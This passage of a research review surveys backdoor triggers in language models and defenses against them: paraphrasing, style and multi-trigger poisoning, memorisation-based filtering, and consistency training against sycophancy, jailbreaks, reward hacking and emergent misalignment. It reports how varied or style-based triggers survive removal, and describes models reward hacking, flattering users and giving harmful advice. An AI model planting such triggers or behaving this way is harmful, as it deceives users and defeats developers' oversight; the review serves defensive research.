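| Syntax | AG News, by topic | 94.3% | 66.0% | 77.6% | 10.2% |

Paraphrasing did little better than ONION against inserted words but much better against style and syntax triggers, which ONION cannot remove by deleting a word. About a third of the texts with the syntax trigger still kept the attacker's label after rewording. Paraphrasing also wrongly rejects some clean texts, between 3% and 9% of them in the last three rows if the test sets held equal numbers of clean and triggered texts.

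This is good evidence that a well-chosen paraphrase can break many triggers when a model is in use, but it doesn't show what paraphrasing would do in training. The test also requires the model's output to be a short label that should stay the same when the input is paraphrased. A chatbot's answers vary with wording even without a trigger, so a defender could not reject every prompt whose answer changed.

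### Styles that survive rewording

When told only to paraphrase, ChatGPT often just replaced a few words with synonyms. Yan and colleagues show three examples in which it left the trigger in place: a syntax template, biblical English and the inserted word "likelihood". Telling it to sound like a gossiping schoolgirl did remove the biblical style, because this pushed the text towards modern words and simpler grammar.

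That instruction worked because it moved texts away from the particular trigger. It could backfire against a different one. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) showed that a single attribute of style can be a trigger. They poisoned 5% of a set of film reviews with texts that had the attribute and kept their correct labels. Short, choppy sentences then produced the attacker's label 99.8% of the time, old-fashioned diction 99.7% and internet slang 97.3%. If slang is the trigger, a defender who rewords everything as gossip may add it to clean texts.

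When You and Lowd poisoned the data with plain paraphrases in no set style, the attack success rate (ASR) was only 10.9%. It rose to 83.3% when they explicitly asked for a "conversational and engaging tone", an attribute they had extracted from those same paraphrases. For the attack to work well, the attribute evidently has to be fairly consistent across the poisoned examples.

You and Lowd did not test paraphrasing as a defence, so their results do not show how often attribute triggers survive it. They did test other newer defences, none of which removed the slang trigger. Its attack success rate fell from 97.3% to 71.3% under BadActs and to 83.0% under MDP, both of which work while the classifier is in use. CUBE, which clusters the training texts to find poisoned ones, cut the rate to 38.9%.

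Back-translation, in which a program translates a text into another language and back, is a common alternative to asking for a paraphrase. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) studied chatbot backdoors whose triggers were worded differently for each prompt. These triggers survived round trips through three languages. Back-translation also failed against their fixed trigger, an ordinary sentence like "Now answer the question", which is unsurprising because a short, plain sentence often returns from translation almost unchanged. It might work better against a rare word with no meaning.

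### Rewording clean examples and correcting triggered ones

In training, the effect of a paraphrase depends on which examples the developer rewords and which answer goes with them.

Rewording only clean examples would probably leave most triggers working, as further training on ordinary text did in Bouger and colleagues' control run. Style triggers may be an exception. If the trigger is biblical English and some of the paraphrases happen to sound biblical, those paraphrases pair the trigger with the right answer.

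Gao, Stokes and colleagues deliberately create examples that contain a trigger but keep the correct label. An attacker turns a text x with the correct label y into a poisoned example (A(x), y′), where A rewrites the text to include the trigger and y′ is the attacker's label. Their method, Benign Backdoor Augmentation, adds (A(x), y) instead, so the model learns from suspicious syntax or synonyms paired with correct labels. They first trained a BERT classifier on trusted film reviews and these correctly labeled examples, then continued training on new data, up to 30% of which was poisoned. They report that the method effectively reduces attacks that use syntax or unusual synonyms.

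The defender does not need to know the exact trigger, but must know the method that produced it. Gao, Stokes and colleagues argue that this is realistic because inconspicuous text triggers come from small public sets, such as the sentence templates that one paraphrasing program supports. The attacks by You and Lowd weaken that argument, because a modern language model can rewrite a text to fit almost any attribute someone can describe, so the set of possible triggers is no longer small. The defense was also never designed for secret inserted words, which an attacker can choose from an unlimited supply.

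In the remaining case, an unsuspecting developer also rewords the poisoned examples and keeps their bad answers. This could widen the trigger for the same reason that shifted copies of a patch did, as long as the trigger is recognisable in the new wordings.

### One phrase compared with six wordings

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Conversation*, compared training on one phrase with training on several wordings of it, using models that both chat and generate images. In their attack, a private remark early in a chat causes the model to put an invisible watermark in a later, unrelated picture. Someone who finds the picture online and has the matching detector can then tell that the user had disclosed, say, a pregnancy.

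The study covers thirteen disclosures. For each, Braun and colleagues wrote an exact phrase and ten paraphrases by hand. Some paraphrases are close synonyms, while others never name the subject, such as "My due date is coming up next month" for "I am pregnant". The researchers normally trained on the exact phrase and five paraphrases, and kept the other five for testing.

For ten of the disclosures, they also trained a matching version on the exact phrase alone. For the two models, OmniGen2 and BAGEL, the table gives the share of pictures in which the detector found the watermark after a paraphrased disclosure. The detection threshold wrongly flags 5% of pictures from neutral chats.

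| Disclosure | OmniGen2, one phrase | OmniGen2, six wordings | BAGEL, one phrase | BAGEL, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a criminal record | 86.0% | 83.0% | 15.2% | 95.4% |
| I just got fired | 77.0% | 100% | 21.6% | 87.4% |
| I am bankrupt | 85.0% | 99.8% | 32.0% | 84.8% |
| I won the jackpot | 99.0% | 99.6% | 40.2% | 79.8% |
| I am gay | 99.0% | 99.8% | 44.6% | 87.0% |
| I am in recovery | 99.0% | 100% | 54.8% | 74.6% |
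| I am HIV positive | 94.0% | 79.2% | 69.4% | 96.0% |
| I am autistic | 85.0% | 57.2% | 78.8% | 88.2% |
| I like antifa | 34.6% | 100% | 80.6% | 98.4% |
| I am Hindu | 96.0% | 99.0% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| Average | 85.5% | 91.8% | 53.0% | 88.6% |

On BAGEL, training on several wordings widened every trigger, often greatly. On OmniGen2, the average gain of six points came almost entirely from one disclosure, "I like antifa". Without it, the average change was about zero. Three triggers became less reliable. Braun and colleagues conclude that paraphrases mainly help the weakest triggers and do not improve all of them.

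The single-phrase columns show that OmniGen2 usually responded to paraphrases even though it had seen only one wording of each disclosure. It must have learned something close to the meaning without any paraphrase training, much as models can respond to reworded inoculation prompts (training instructions that openly ask for an unwanted behaviour). Training on extra wordings could therefore add little. BAGEL kept closer to the exact phrase, so it had more to gain from them.

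The drop from 85.0% to 57.2% for "I am autistic" is harder to explain. Each training chat used one wording chosen at random, so the model saw each wording less often, which may have weakened the link. The drop could also be due to chance, because the main training runs all used the same random seed.

The comparison also does not show how far the triggers spread. The neutral chats were about everyday subjects such as meal planning and travel, and Braun and colleagues had removed words related to the sensitive topics from them. A low rate of false alarms on these chats does not show how the model would respond to "My sister is pregnant" or "I am not pregnant". The model may have learned to respond to the disclosure itself or to the whole topic, and only tests with near misses like these could show which.

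This also differs from ordinary paraphrase training in two other ways. The attacker chose the paraphrases and trained the model directly to produce the watermark, with a separate loss term that made the watermark easier to detect after disclosures than after neutral chats. A developer unaware of the trigger would have neither carefully chosen paraphrases nor that extra term. The experiment shows that rewording a trigger while keeping the bad behaviour can widen the trigger considerably, but it probably overstates how reliably this would happen by accident.

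### Similar triggers that reinforce each other

An attacker can also plant several distinct triggers in one model. If they are similar, the result should resemble training on several versions of a single trigger. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*. They trained small language models to classify texts, with 150 poisoned examples for each trigger. One model learned only the trigger "James Bond". Others also learned further two-word triggers that were either close to "James Bond" in the model's *embedding space*, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", or far from it. In an embedding space, each word is a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways tend to have similar lists.

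They then tested parts of the trigger and versions with other words in the middle, such as "James Super Bond". The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama 3.2-3B. In a related test, a non-trigger phrase produced the attacker's label about 20% of the time, so that is roughly the rate of ordinary mistakes.

| Test phrase | "James Bond" only | With similar triggers | With dissimilar triggers |
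|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| James | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| Bond | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| One word in between | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Three words in between | 45.1% | 87.2% | 48.7% |
| Twenty words in between | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

The models with similar triggers were trained on more poisoned examples than the model with one trigger, but so were the models with dissimilar triggers, and their triggers widened very little. Similarity must therefore account for most of the widening. The success rate of the exact phrase barely changed, so a developer who tested only "James Bond" would have noticed no difference between the three models.

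The result fits the view that a model trained on several related versions of a trigger learns what they share, although "Jim Bar" is not a paraphrase of "James Bond" and closeness in embedding space is only loosely related to meaning. What the versions shared in this case is less clear, but it might be a small group of male first names or names in general. The phrase "Tom Jerry" stayed near 20%, but Sivapiromrat and colleagues used it with a different set of triggers ("James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France"), so it does not show how far the similar ones spread.

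### Varied wordings are harder to train away

A wide trigger should also be harder to remove with corrected examples, because the examples have to cover more of it. Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned training data to teach a chatbot to prefer harmful answers when a trigger was present. They compared a trigger that was the same sentence every time with one that was worded differently for each prompt, and the two worked about equally well with a few per cent of the data poisoned.

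Pathmanathan and colleagues then gave a defender some of the triggers. The defender put them in front of clean prompts and trained the model to prefer harmless answers. The defender had one trigger to work with for the fixed sentence and up to 1,000 for the varied wordings, as many as the researchers had used to poison the model. The defender also attached each varied trigger to several similar prompts so that the corrected examples would look natural. The varied triggers kept more of their effect than the fixed sentence in every setting, including when the defender knew 1,000 of them.

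This is a little surprising, because if 1,000 poisoned examples taught the model a general pattern, one might expect 1,000 corrected ones to teach it to ignore that pattern. The model may have learned exceptions for the wordings in the corrected examples and kept the general rule for the rest. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test this directly, but they found that the rule covered many new wordings. They generated 100 new versions of the trigger for each of 512 test prompts, and on average 40% to 60% of them worked. The attacker's own paraphraser, which had been trained to write triggers, produced these versions, so a user's ordinary rewording would probably set off the behaviour less often.

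But variety alone does not make a good trigger. When Pathmanathan and colleagues simply rewrote the poisoned prompts in an informal style, the chatbot did not reliably learn the backdoor. Style attributes worked well for You and Lowd in classifiers that choose between only a few labels, but teaching a chatbot to give harmful answers seems to need a clearer signal. A developer's paraphraser could therefore weaken a chatbot's trigger if the paraphrases vary too much to share a clear pattern.

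### Repetition and the case for rewording everything

The case for removal is strongest if text backdoors depend on repetition. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that they do. Language models tend to memorise passages that occur many times in the training data. The paper extends this idea from whole passages to *elements*, which can be words, phrases, clauses, sentence structures or styles. It treats a backdoor as an element that the model has memorised together with a label.

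They support this with a bound from statistics. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R < R̂ + √( (ln d + ln(1/δ)) / (2N) )

R is the model's error on new texts that contain the trigger, counting any label except the attacker's as an error. R̂ is the same error on the N training texts that contain the trigger, and d is the number of models the training could have produced. A larger N makes the last term smaller, so we can be more certain that a model that fits the poisoned examples will respond to the trigger in new texts.

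The bound suggests the direction of the effect but is too loose to estimate its size. BERT has about 110 million weights. If each is stored in 32 bits, ln d is about 2.4 billion, and with 692 poisoned texts the last term is over 1,000, while an error rate can be at most 1. A looser upper bound also does not prove that the backdoor gets weaker.

Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 6,920 film reviews. With 25 or fewer poisoned examples, the attack success rate stayed below 50%. With 0.85% of the reviews poisoned, or about 59 examples, a rare-word trigger succeeded 89.5% of the time, and at 5% it always succeeded. The attack therefore needs few poisoned examples, and its success rate rises fairly sharply as they are added.

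Their own defence uses repetition to find triggers. It lists every element that occurs in more than 0.5% of the training texts and inserts each into texts that lack it. If inserting an element pushes at least 85% of those texts to one label, the developer deletes all the training texts that contain it and trains a new model. Across four attacks and three datasets, this lowered the average attack success rate from 93.4% to 11.2% and reduced accuracy by less than one point. In a collection of offensive posts, the defence also flagged three common insults that nobody had planted.

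Deleting a poisoned text removes both the trigger and the wrong label. Rewording it keeps the wrong label and may leave the trigger in some texts, and the figures suggest that the rewording would have to be very thorough to work. Suppose an attacker poisons 692 of the 6,920 reviews, or 10%. ParaFuzz's instructions changed the label for about 88% of texts with word or phrase triggers. If a paraphraser removed the trigger from the same share of the poisoned reviews, about 86 would still have it, more than enough to plant a rare-word trigger in Wang and colleagues' experiment. A plain instruction would probably leave more. Rewording looks more promising when the attacker has planted only just enough poison. Souly and colleagues' language models learned a trigger from 250 documents but not from 100, so removing the trigger from 60% of the documents might have been enough, although an attacker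 who expected this could add more.

The count also depends on what the model treats as the same element. If a paraphraser turned 300 copies of "I watch this 3D movie" into 300 different remarks about seeing a film in 3D, the exact sentence would almost disappear from the data. But the remarks would still share an idea, and the model could learn from them together, as Sivapiromrat and colleagues' models seem to have done with similar names.

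Pathmanathan and colleagues' results also challenge one part of the memorisation account. Wang and colleagues say triggers that differ for every input have a low success rate unless the attacker controls the training process. Pathmanathan and colleagues planted such triggers using only poisoned data, which contained no repeated phrase that a search could find. Their chatbots were much larger than BERT and may have learned a shared pattern too subtle for Wang and colleagues' list of elements to capture. If so, repetition still matters, but a developer cannot measure it by counting words, templates and styles.

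In the ordinary case, a developer who suspects nothing paraphrases a whole poisoned training set and keeps the answers. None of these studies tests this case and measures how the model then responds to both the original trigger and its near misses. The existing results suggest that the outcome would depend on the trigger. A rare word that the paraphraser nearly always drops could disappear, while a fixed sentence might be replaced by a family of related ones. A trigger based on meaning would keep all its examples and gain new wordings.

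Many accidental triggers are probably closer to the last kind. For example, a paraphrase of one of the questions that taught Tülu 3 to deny true inventions would still be about an invention, and the answer would still reject the premise. Training on such paraphrases would show the model more ways of asking about an invention, all followed by a denial, so it might well deny true inventions in response to more wordings of the question than before.

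## Which answer does consistency training hold constant?

A developer who paraphrases a training set keeps each original text's answer, good or bad. Consistency training takes the answer from the model instead, so it needs few or no labels. Its effect on an unwanted behaviour depends largely on which answer the model copies. The training could remove a trigger if the model copies a normal answer onto inputs with that trigger, or spread the behaviour if the model copies an unwanted answer onto other inputs.

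### Agreement on a bad answer

Consistency training minimises the average distance between a model's responses to two versions of a prompt. That distance is zero whenever the two responses match, even if both are wrong. A model can therefore reduce the average to zero by giving the same answer to every prompt.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, saw this happen to MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. They wanted it to give the same answer to different wordings of a yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray. In one case it had answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" but no to "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing. They first trained it to minimise

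½ · [ KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p) ]

Here p and p′ are the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for the two wordings, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and p′ are equal. During the first pass through the training data, the model began answering "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

Adding a penalty for wrong answers prevented the collapse. On 158 test questions, rewording the question then changed the answer in 4.4% of cases, down from 14.6%. Accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 84.2% before training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the penalty requires the correct answer to every training question, and much of the appeal of consistency training is that it doesn't need correct answers.

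### Matching words and matching activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT) are less prone to this collapse because they copy in only one direction, from a clean prompt to an altered, or "wrapped", one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives an arithmetic example. The clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2?", with 4 as answer (A) and 5 as answer (B). The wrapped prompt is the same question preceded by "A math expert usually answers (B)."

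BCT matches the model's outputs. If the recorded answer to the clean prompt is "(A)", the developer trains the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. To do this, the developer minimises −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the t-th token of the recorded answer.

The recorded answers stay fixed during training and differ from question to question, so a model that always answered "(A)" would have a high loss.

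ACT matches the model's activations while it reads the prompt, before it answers. It minimises the average, over tokens t and layers l, of

‖ hₜₗ(wrapped) − h⁰ₜₗ(clean) ‖²

Here hₜₗ is the list of activations at token t in layer l, and h⁰ₜₗ is the corresponding list in the original model. The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, which in the example make up the whole arithmetic question. Training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues matched activations at every position.

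The ACT loss doesn't specify an answer. The idea is that a model with the same internal state after both prompts should respond the same way to both. To test this, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read wrapped prompts. The model then resisted the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. After ACT the figure was 64%, so training achieved only part of the effect of copying.

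Both methods rely on the clean answer being worth copying. Suppose a developer applies BCT to Khilar's model, which agrees with a user's wrong guess about a capital city when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question. The effect should depend on which prompt contains the phrase.

| Where the phrase appears | Recorded answer | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped prompt only | Corrects the user | Correcting the user despite the phrase (removal) |
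| Clean prompt only | Agrees with the user | Agreeing without the phrase (spreading) |
| Both prompts | Agrees with the user | Agreeing when the phrase comes with other wordings (possible spreading) |
| Neither prompt | Corrects the user | Nothing that involves the phrase |

These outcomes follow from the loss, but a real model might not learn them fully. Only a developer who knows the phrase can be sure of creating the conditions in the first row. Someone could create those in the second row without noticing if they collect clean prompts from real users and have another model paraphrase them, because paraphrasers often drop a phrase that adds no meaning.

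### When the clean answers are good

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's commercial model. To reduce sycophancy, they trained the models on quiz questions in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. They then tested the models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with and without a user's suggestion. Both methods made the models resist wrong suggestions more often, by similar amounts, and BCT did not reduce accuracy on questions without a suggestion.

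They also trained the models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. BCT reduced the jailbreak success rate on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests. Averaged over two sets, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But after BCT, Gemini answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% after ACT.

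These jailbreak results depend on a filter. Irpan and colleagues kept a request only if the model refused the plain version and answered the jailbroken one, so every target answer was a refusal. They warn that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Because such a filter checks the answer, it could remove a bad target even if nobody knew what had triggered it. But the answer has to be recognisably bad, and a filter for refusals would not detect that a model had wrongly denied a true invention.

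BCT's success against sycophancy was also less general than ACT's. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained five open models and measured how much more often each picked a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. On average, ACT reduced this effect to 4% of its original size, while BCT reduced it to 78%. Matching outputs and matching activations can therefore have very different effects even when the clean answers come from the same model.

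### Training models that are already flawed

Africa and Mani studied what happens when the model doing the copying already misbehaves. They deliberately gave faults to seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which made 108 flawed models in all. There were four faults:

- *Reward hacking* is exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that only passes the given tests.
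- *Emergent misalignment* is harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on a narrow one, in this case risky financial advice.
- *Sycophancy* came from about twenty arithmetic problems in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer. The models then confirmed wrong answers too.
- The *spurious correlation* was a link between the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review and a positive rating.

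The study applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs. In the five methods other than BCT and ACT, the model writes its own new training answers, for example by making three attempts and keeping the most probable, or by revising a first draft. The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The last column shows a control in which the model trained on its single most likely answer to each prompt, with no comparison or revision.

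| Fault | Rate before | ACT | BCT | Other five methods | Self-training control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −9.1 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | +9.5 | −13.2 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | +18.8 | +10.0 | +4.2 | −0.7 |

ACT and BCT reduced the first two faults in at least 19 of 20 runs each, but ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. BCT's ten-point increase in sycophancy was not statistically significant (p = 0.26), since sycophancy fell in seven of its 20 runs. But across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs, which is strong evidence that these methods tended to increase it in these models.

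The spurious correlation is the fault most like a narrow trigger, because a single word sets it off. ACT made it worse on average and BCT made it better, but neither change was significant. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that consistency training removes or spreads that kind of trigger.

The large effects of ACT and BCT also came with signs of general damage. The models averaged 28% on MMLU after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. Guessing would score about 25%. Some of the fall in reward hacking may be lost ability, because a model that can no longer do a task can't cheat at it effectively either. The damage could also have raised the sycophancy scores. A second model had to classify every reply to a wrong answer as agreement or correction, and a model that can no longer do arithmetic is less able to correct a wrong answer.

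Irpan and colleagues did not see this damage on MMLU. One difference is that they took the clean target from the original model, whereas Africa and Mani recomputed it at every training step, apparently with the partly trained model. A target that changes during training could drift towards something useless, as it did in the medical model.

The self-training control reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment about as much as the other five methods did on average, so much of their benefit probably came from training the model on its own answers, whether or not those answers were checked for agreement. This does not explain the larger effect of BCT, which reduced reward hacking by 34.4 points more than the control on the same models.

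Sycophancy behaved differently, since the control left it almost unchanged while four of the five methods increased it on average. Africa and Mani suggest that choosing or revising answers caused the increase. But only one of the five methods differed significantly from the control, and their own analysis of selection gives this explanation little support. Choosing the answer a method scores highest makes the training data worse if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and improves the data if they are less likely to be. They found that the probability of misalignment varied with score by less than ten percentage points in most cases, including sycophancy, so the choice should have had little effect.

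The model's earlier training also affected the results. When Africa and Mani applied the five answer-writing methods to Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version, which has learned only to continue text, and fell by 0.2 points in the version already trained as an assistant. Such methods may therefore be most dangerous when a developer applies them before assistant training.

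### What the clean targets contained

Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and Irpan and colleagues' favourable ones to the models' starting state. Africa and Mani's models were systematically sycophantic before consistency training, so the clean answers were often sycophantic too, and training the models to copy them would reinforce the sycophancy.

This explanation is plausible in general, but their published example does not fit it well. In that example, the wrapped prompt includes a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, while the clean prompt only asks for the solution. The clean prompt gives the model no opinion to agree with, so a wrong answer to it could hardly be sycophantic. Counting the sycophantic answers among the clean targets and repeating the training without them would test the explanation.

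They also conjecture more broadly that consistency training suppresses brittle behaviours, which change when the prompt changes, and amplifies stable ones. As evidence, they had an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model answer the same prompts. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models, whereas the conjecture is about one model's answers to altered versions of a prompt.

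In all ten runs with the largest models (70 billion parameters), the five answer-writing methods increased reward hacking, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the behaviour stable. That would reconcile these results with the conjecture, but they did not measure this, and they ran each combination only once.

Whether a behaviour is stable must also depend on how the input is altered. The deer classifier still responds to a square when noise is added to the image, but not when the image is flipped. Before training, a developer could measure how often an unwanted answer persists under the planned alterations, but would need some examples of that answer.

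### Suggestions that happen to be right

Training a model to match its clean answer can teach it to ignore too much, even when that answer is good. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied cues, hints such as "I believe the answer is B" that suggest an answer without giving evidence. They trained two small assistant models, from the Gemma and Llama families, on 1,213 multiple-choice questions with a cue before each question. Besides BCT and ACT, they tested a method that matches attention patterns (AttCT) and one that uses reinforcement learning to match how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the cue (RMCT).

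All four methods made the models follow the trained cue less often, by about as much when it named the correct answer as when it named a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, adding a cue that named either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue more than half the time. Depending on the method, the drop for correct cues ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues.

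This largely follows from the objective, because the loss is lowest when the model ignores the cue, whether or not the cue is right. In training, the cue named the correct answer only 20% of the time, no better than a random guess among four options, so the models had little basis for relying on it. The test is also demanding because it uses questions the model cannot answer alone, so the model may have no way to tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

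Changing the targets did not solve the problem. In one variant of BCT, Gupta and colleagues used the true answers to correct the target whenever the cue was right and the model's own answer was wrong, and discarded examples where both were wrong. On Gemma, correct cues lost less influence, but so did wrong cues. The training still seemed to change how much weight the model gave the cue, without making that weight depend on whether the cue was right.

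Self-training had mixed effects here too. On Gemma, training on the same recorded answers without any cues reduced following of the trained cue two thirds as much as BCT did. On Llama, it increased cue following.

### Suggestions in a new place

All the training cues came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to after the answer options, most of the improvement disappeared. Cues are more persuasive in some positions than in others, so the researchers also compared cues that the original models had followed about equally often. Among these, ACT reduced Llama's harmful cue following by 82% when the cue came before the options, but by only 17% when it came after. When the cue was at the very end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT reduced harmful cue following by less than a tenth on either model, and BCT made Llama follow harmful cues slightly more often than before.

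The effect of RMCT on Llama depended much less on the cue's position. The same seemed true on Gemma, but the trained Gemma model had come to answer D on 54% of questions without a cue. A model biased towards one answer will appear to resist any cue that names a different one. Under a stricter count that allowed for this, RMCT on Gemma removed only 18% of harmful cue following when the cue came just after the options. The bias towards D is a milder form of the collapse in the medical model, and a test that counts only resistance to wrong cues would miss it.

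Spreading the training cues over four positions made BCT work for cues at the end of the prompt on both models, though on Llama it halved its effect for cues at the start. Similarly, the image networks tolerated shifts of a trigger only within the range used in training. The range of alterations in training roughly determines where the new behaviour applies, whether that behaviour is good or bad.

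In another experiment, BCT's effect reversed depending on where the added text appeared. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. They then gave the model biographical facts about people such as Hitler, which can lead a model to adopt the person's views, and scored its answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. BCT raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after. Because the training was unrelated to biographies, these results are better evidence of how unpredictable BCT's side effects can be than of how well it works on the inputs it was designed for.

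### The heads that carry the suggestion

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether training had removed the mechanism behind cue following. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. When a cue still caused an error after training, Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they have without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method, similar to the results in the original models. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

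The model therefore still used the heads after training. But most of the remaining errors involved kinds of cue that the training had not included, so they are weaker evidence about the trained cue. A partial repair would also leave some errors that depend on the same heads, because those are the cases it failed to repair.

Copying parts of the trained models into the originals gave more direct evidence. For ACT and AttCT, most of the improvement came from attention layers before the heads that carry the cue. Copying either of two blocks of these layers reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers, while copying the later layers reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to weaken the cue's signal before it reaches the heads, which would explain why a cue in an untrained position could still reach them.

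However, the improvement did not prove especially fragile. When Gupta and colleagues trained the models for another 125 steps on ordinary instructions, cue following rose in every model, but it also rose in the originals. On Gemma, the difference between the two could have been due to chance.

### Removing a trigger that the developer knows

Gautam and colleagues ran the most direct test of consistency training on a learned trigger. They fine-tuned three assistant models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmful advice, for example about extreme sports. The training included an inoculation prompt that described the bad behaviour and later acted as its trigger. The models almost never gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions without the prompt, but 28.9% to 40.4% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers restored it.

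They then sampled 200 answers from each model without the prompt and used BCT to train the model to give the same answers when the prompt preceded the questions. One pass through these examples reduced misaligned answers with the prompt by 96% to 100%. Training instead on 200 ordinary instructions reduced them only partly, so extra training alone does not explain the result. The result makes sense because the clean answers were good and the trigger was only in the wrapped prompt. A stricter version, which discarded about a third of the sampled answers as misaligned, worked about as well.

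The effect also extended beyond the trigger's exact wording. Gautam and colleagues tried 17 other prompts, including paraphrases of the trigger, general instructions to misbehave, and descriptions of a character who would behave badly. After BCT, the extreme-sports models gave misaligned answers to the paraphrased and indirect prompts at most 3% of the time. For models trained on bad medical or financial advice, the rate was at most 4% for every prompt except the strongest general one, which told the model to be malicious and evil. Some of the remaining misaligned answers may come from the model obeying an explicit instruction rather than responding to the learned trigger.

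This is good evidence that BCT can shrink a trigger region, not just stop one phrase from working. However, the paraphrases resembled the training trigger, so they don't test for dissimilar triggers, which have still worked on repaired image classifiers. The eight test questions also cover only a few of the ways a model could misbehave.

At least as Gautam and colleagues tested it, the method requires knowing the trigger in advance, because every training example included the exact inoculation prompt. A developer who wrote the prompt already has it, but someone who downloads a poisoned model, or whose training data accidentally taught a model a trigger, has no such prompt to use.

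An approximate guess at the trigger might still be enough, since training on the exact prompt also worked for its paraphrases. One could test this by training on the paraphrases alone and then trying the original trigger. But the effect may not reach far, because BCT barely changed how often Llama followed kinds of cue that were absent from its training. Those cues were much more similar to the trained ones than a guess is likely to be to an unknown trigger.

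## Where do conditional behaviours fire outside their training examples?

If training leaves part of an unwanted behaviour in place, a developer needs to know which inputs still trigger it. The developer may not know the trigger but usually has the training data, and could test the model much more efficiently by predicting the remaining triggers from that data. This is difficult because language models often show a behaviour on inputs well beyond the examples that taught it.

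### From insecure code to other subjects

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow subject to many others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers usually measure this with eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and have a second model judge which answers are misaligned (harmful or hostile to people).

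The behaviour was partly conditional even then. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks, as Dubiński and colleagues recount. The original study also included a backdoored model, trained to write insecure code only after a trigger. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar model on 6,000 insecure code examples with a trigger string and 6,000 secure ones without it. The string also triggered misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, which the model otherwise answered normally.

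*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually avoided it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason misalignment generalises so broadly is contested, and cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The percentages below are therefore best compared within a single experiment.

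### Diluting bad examples with good ones

Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways of reducing emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. All three made models behave well on the standard questions, but the models could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the training data.

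In the recipe experiment, none of the harmless recipes contained fish or seafood. Dubiński and colleagues wrote a sea-related version of each of the eight standard questions. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was 8.7% for the fishing trip, 4.3% for making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% for choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner.

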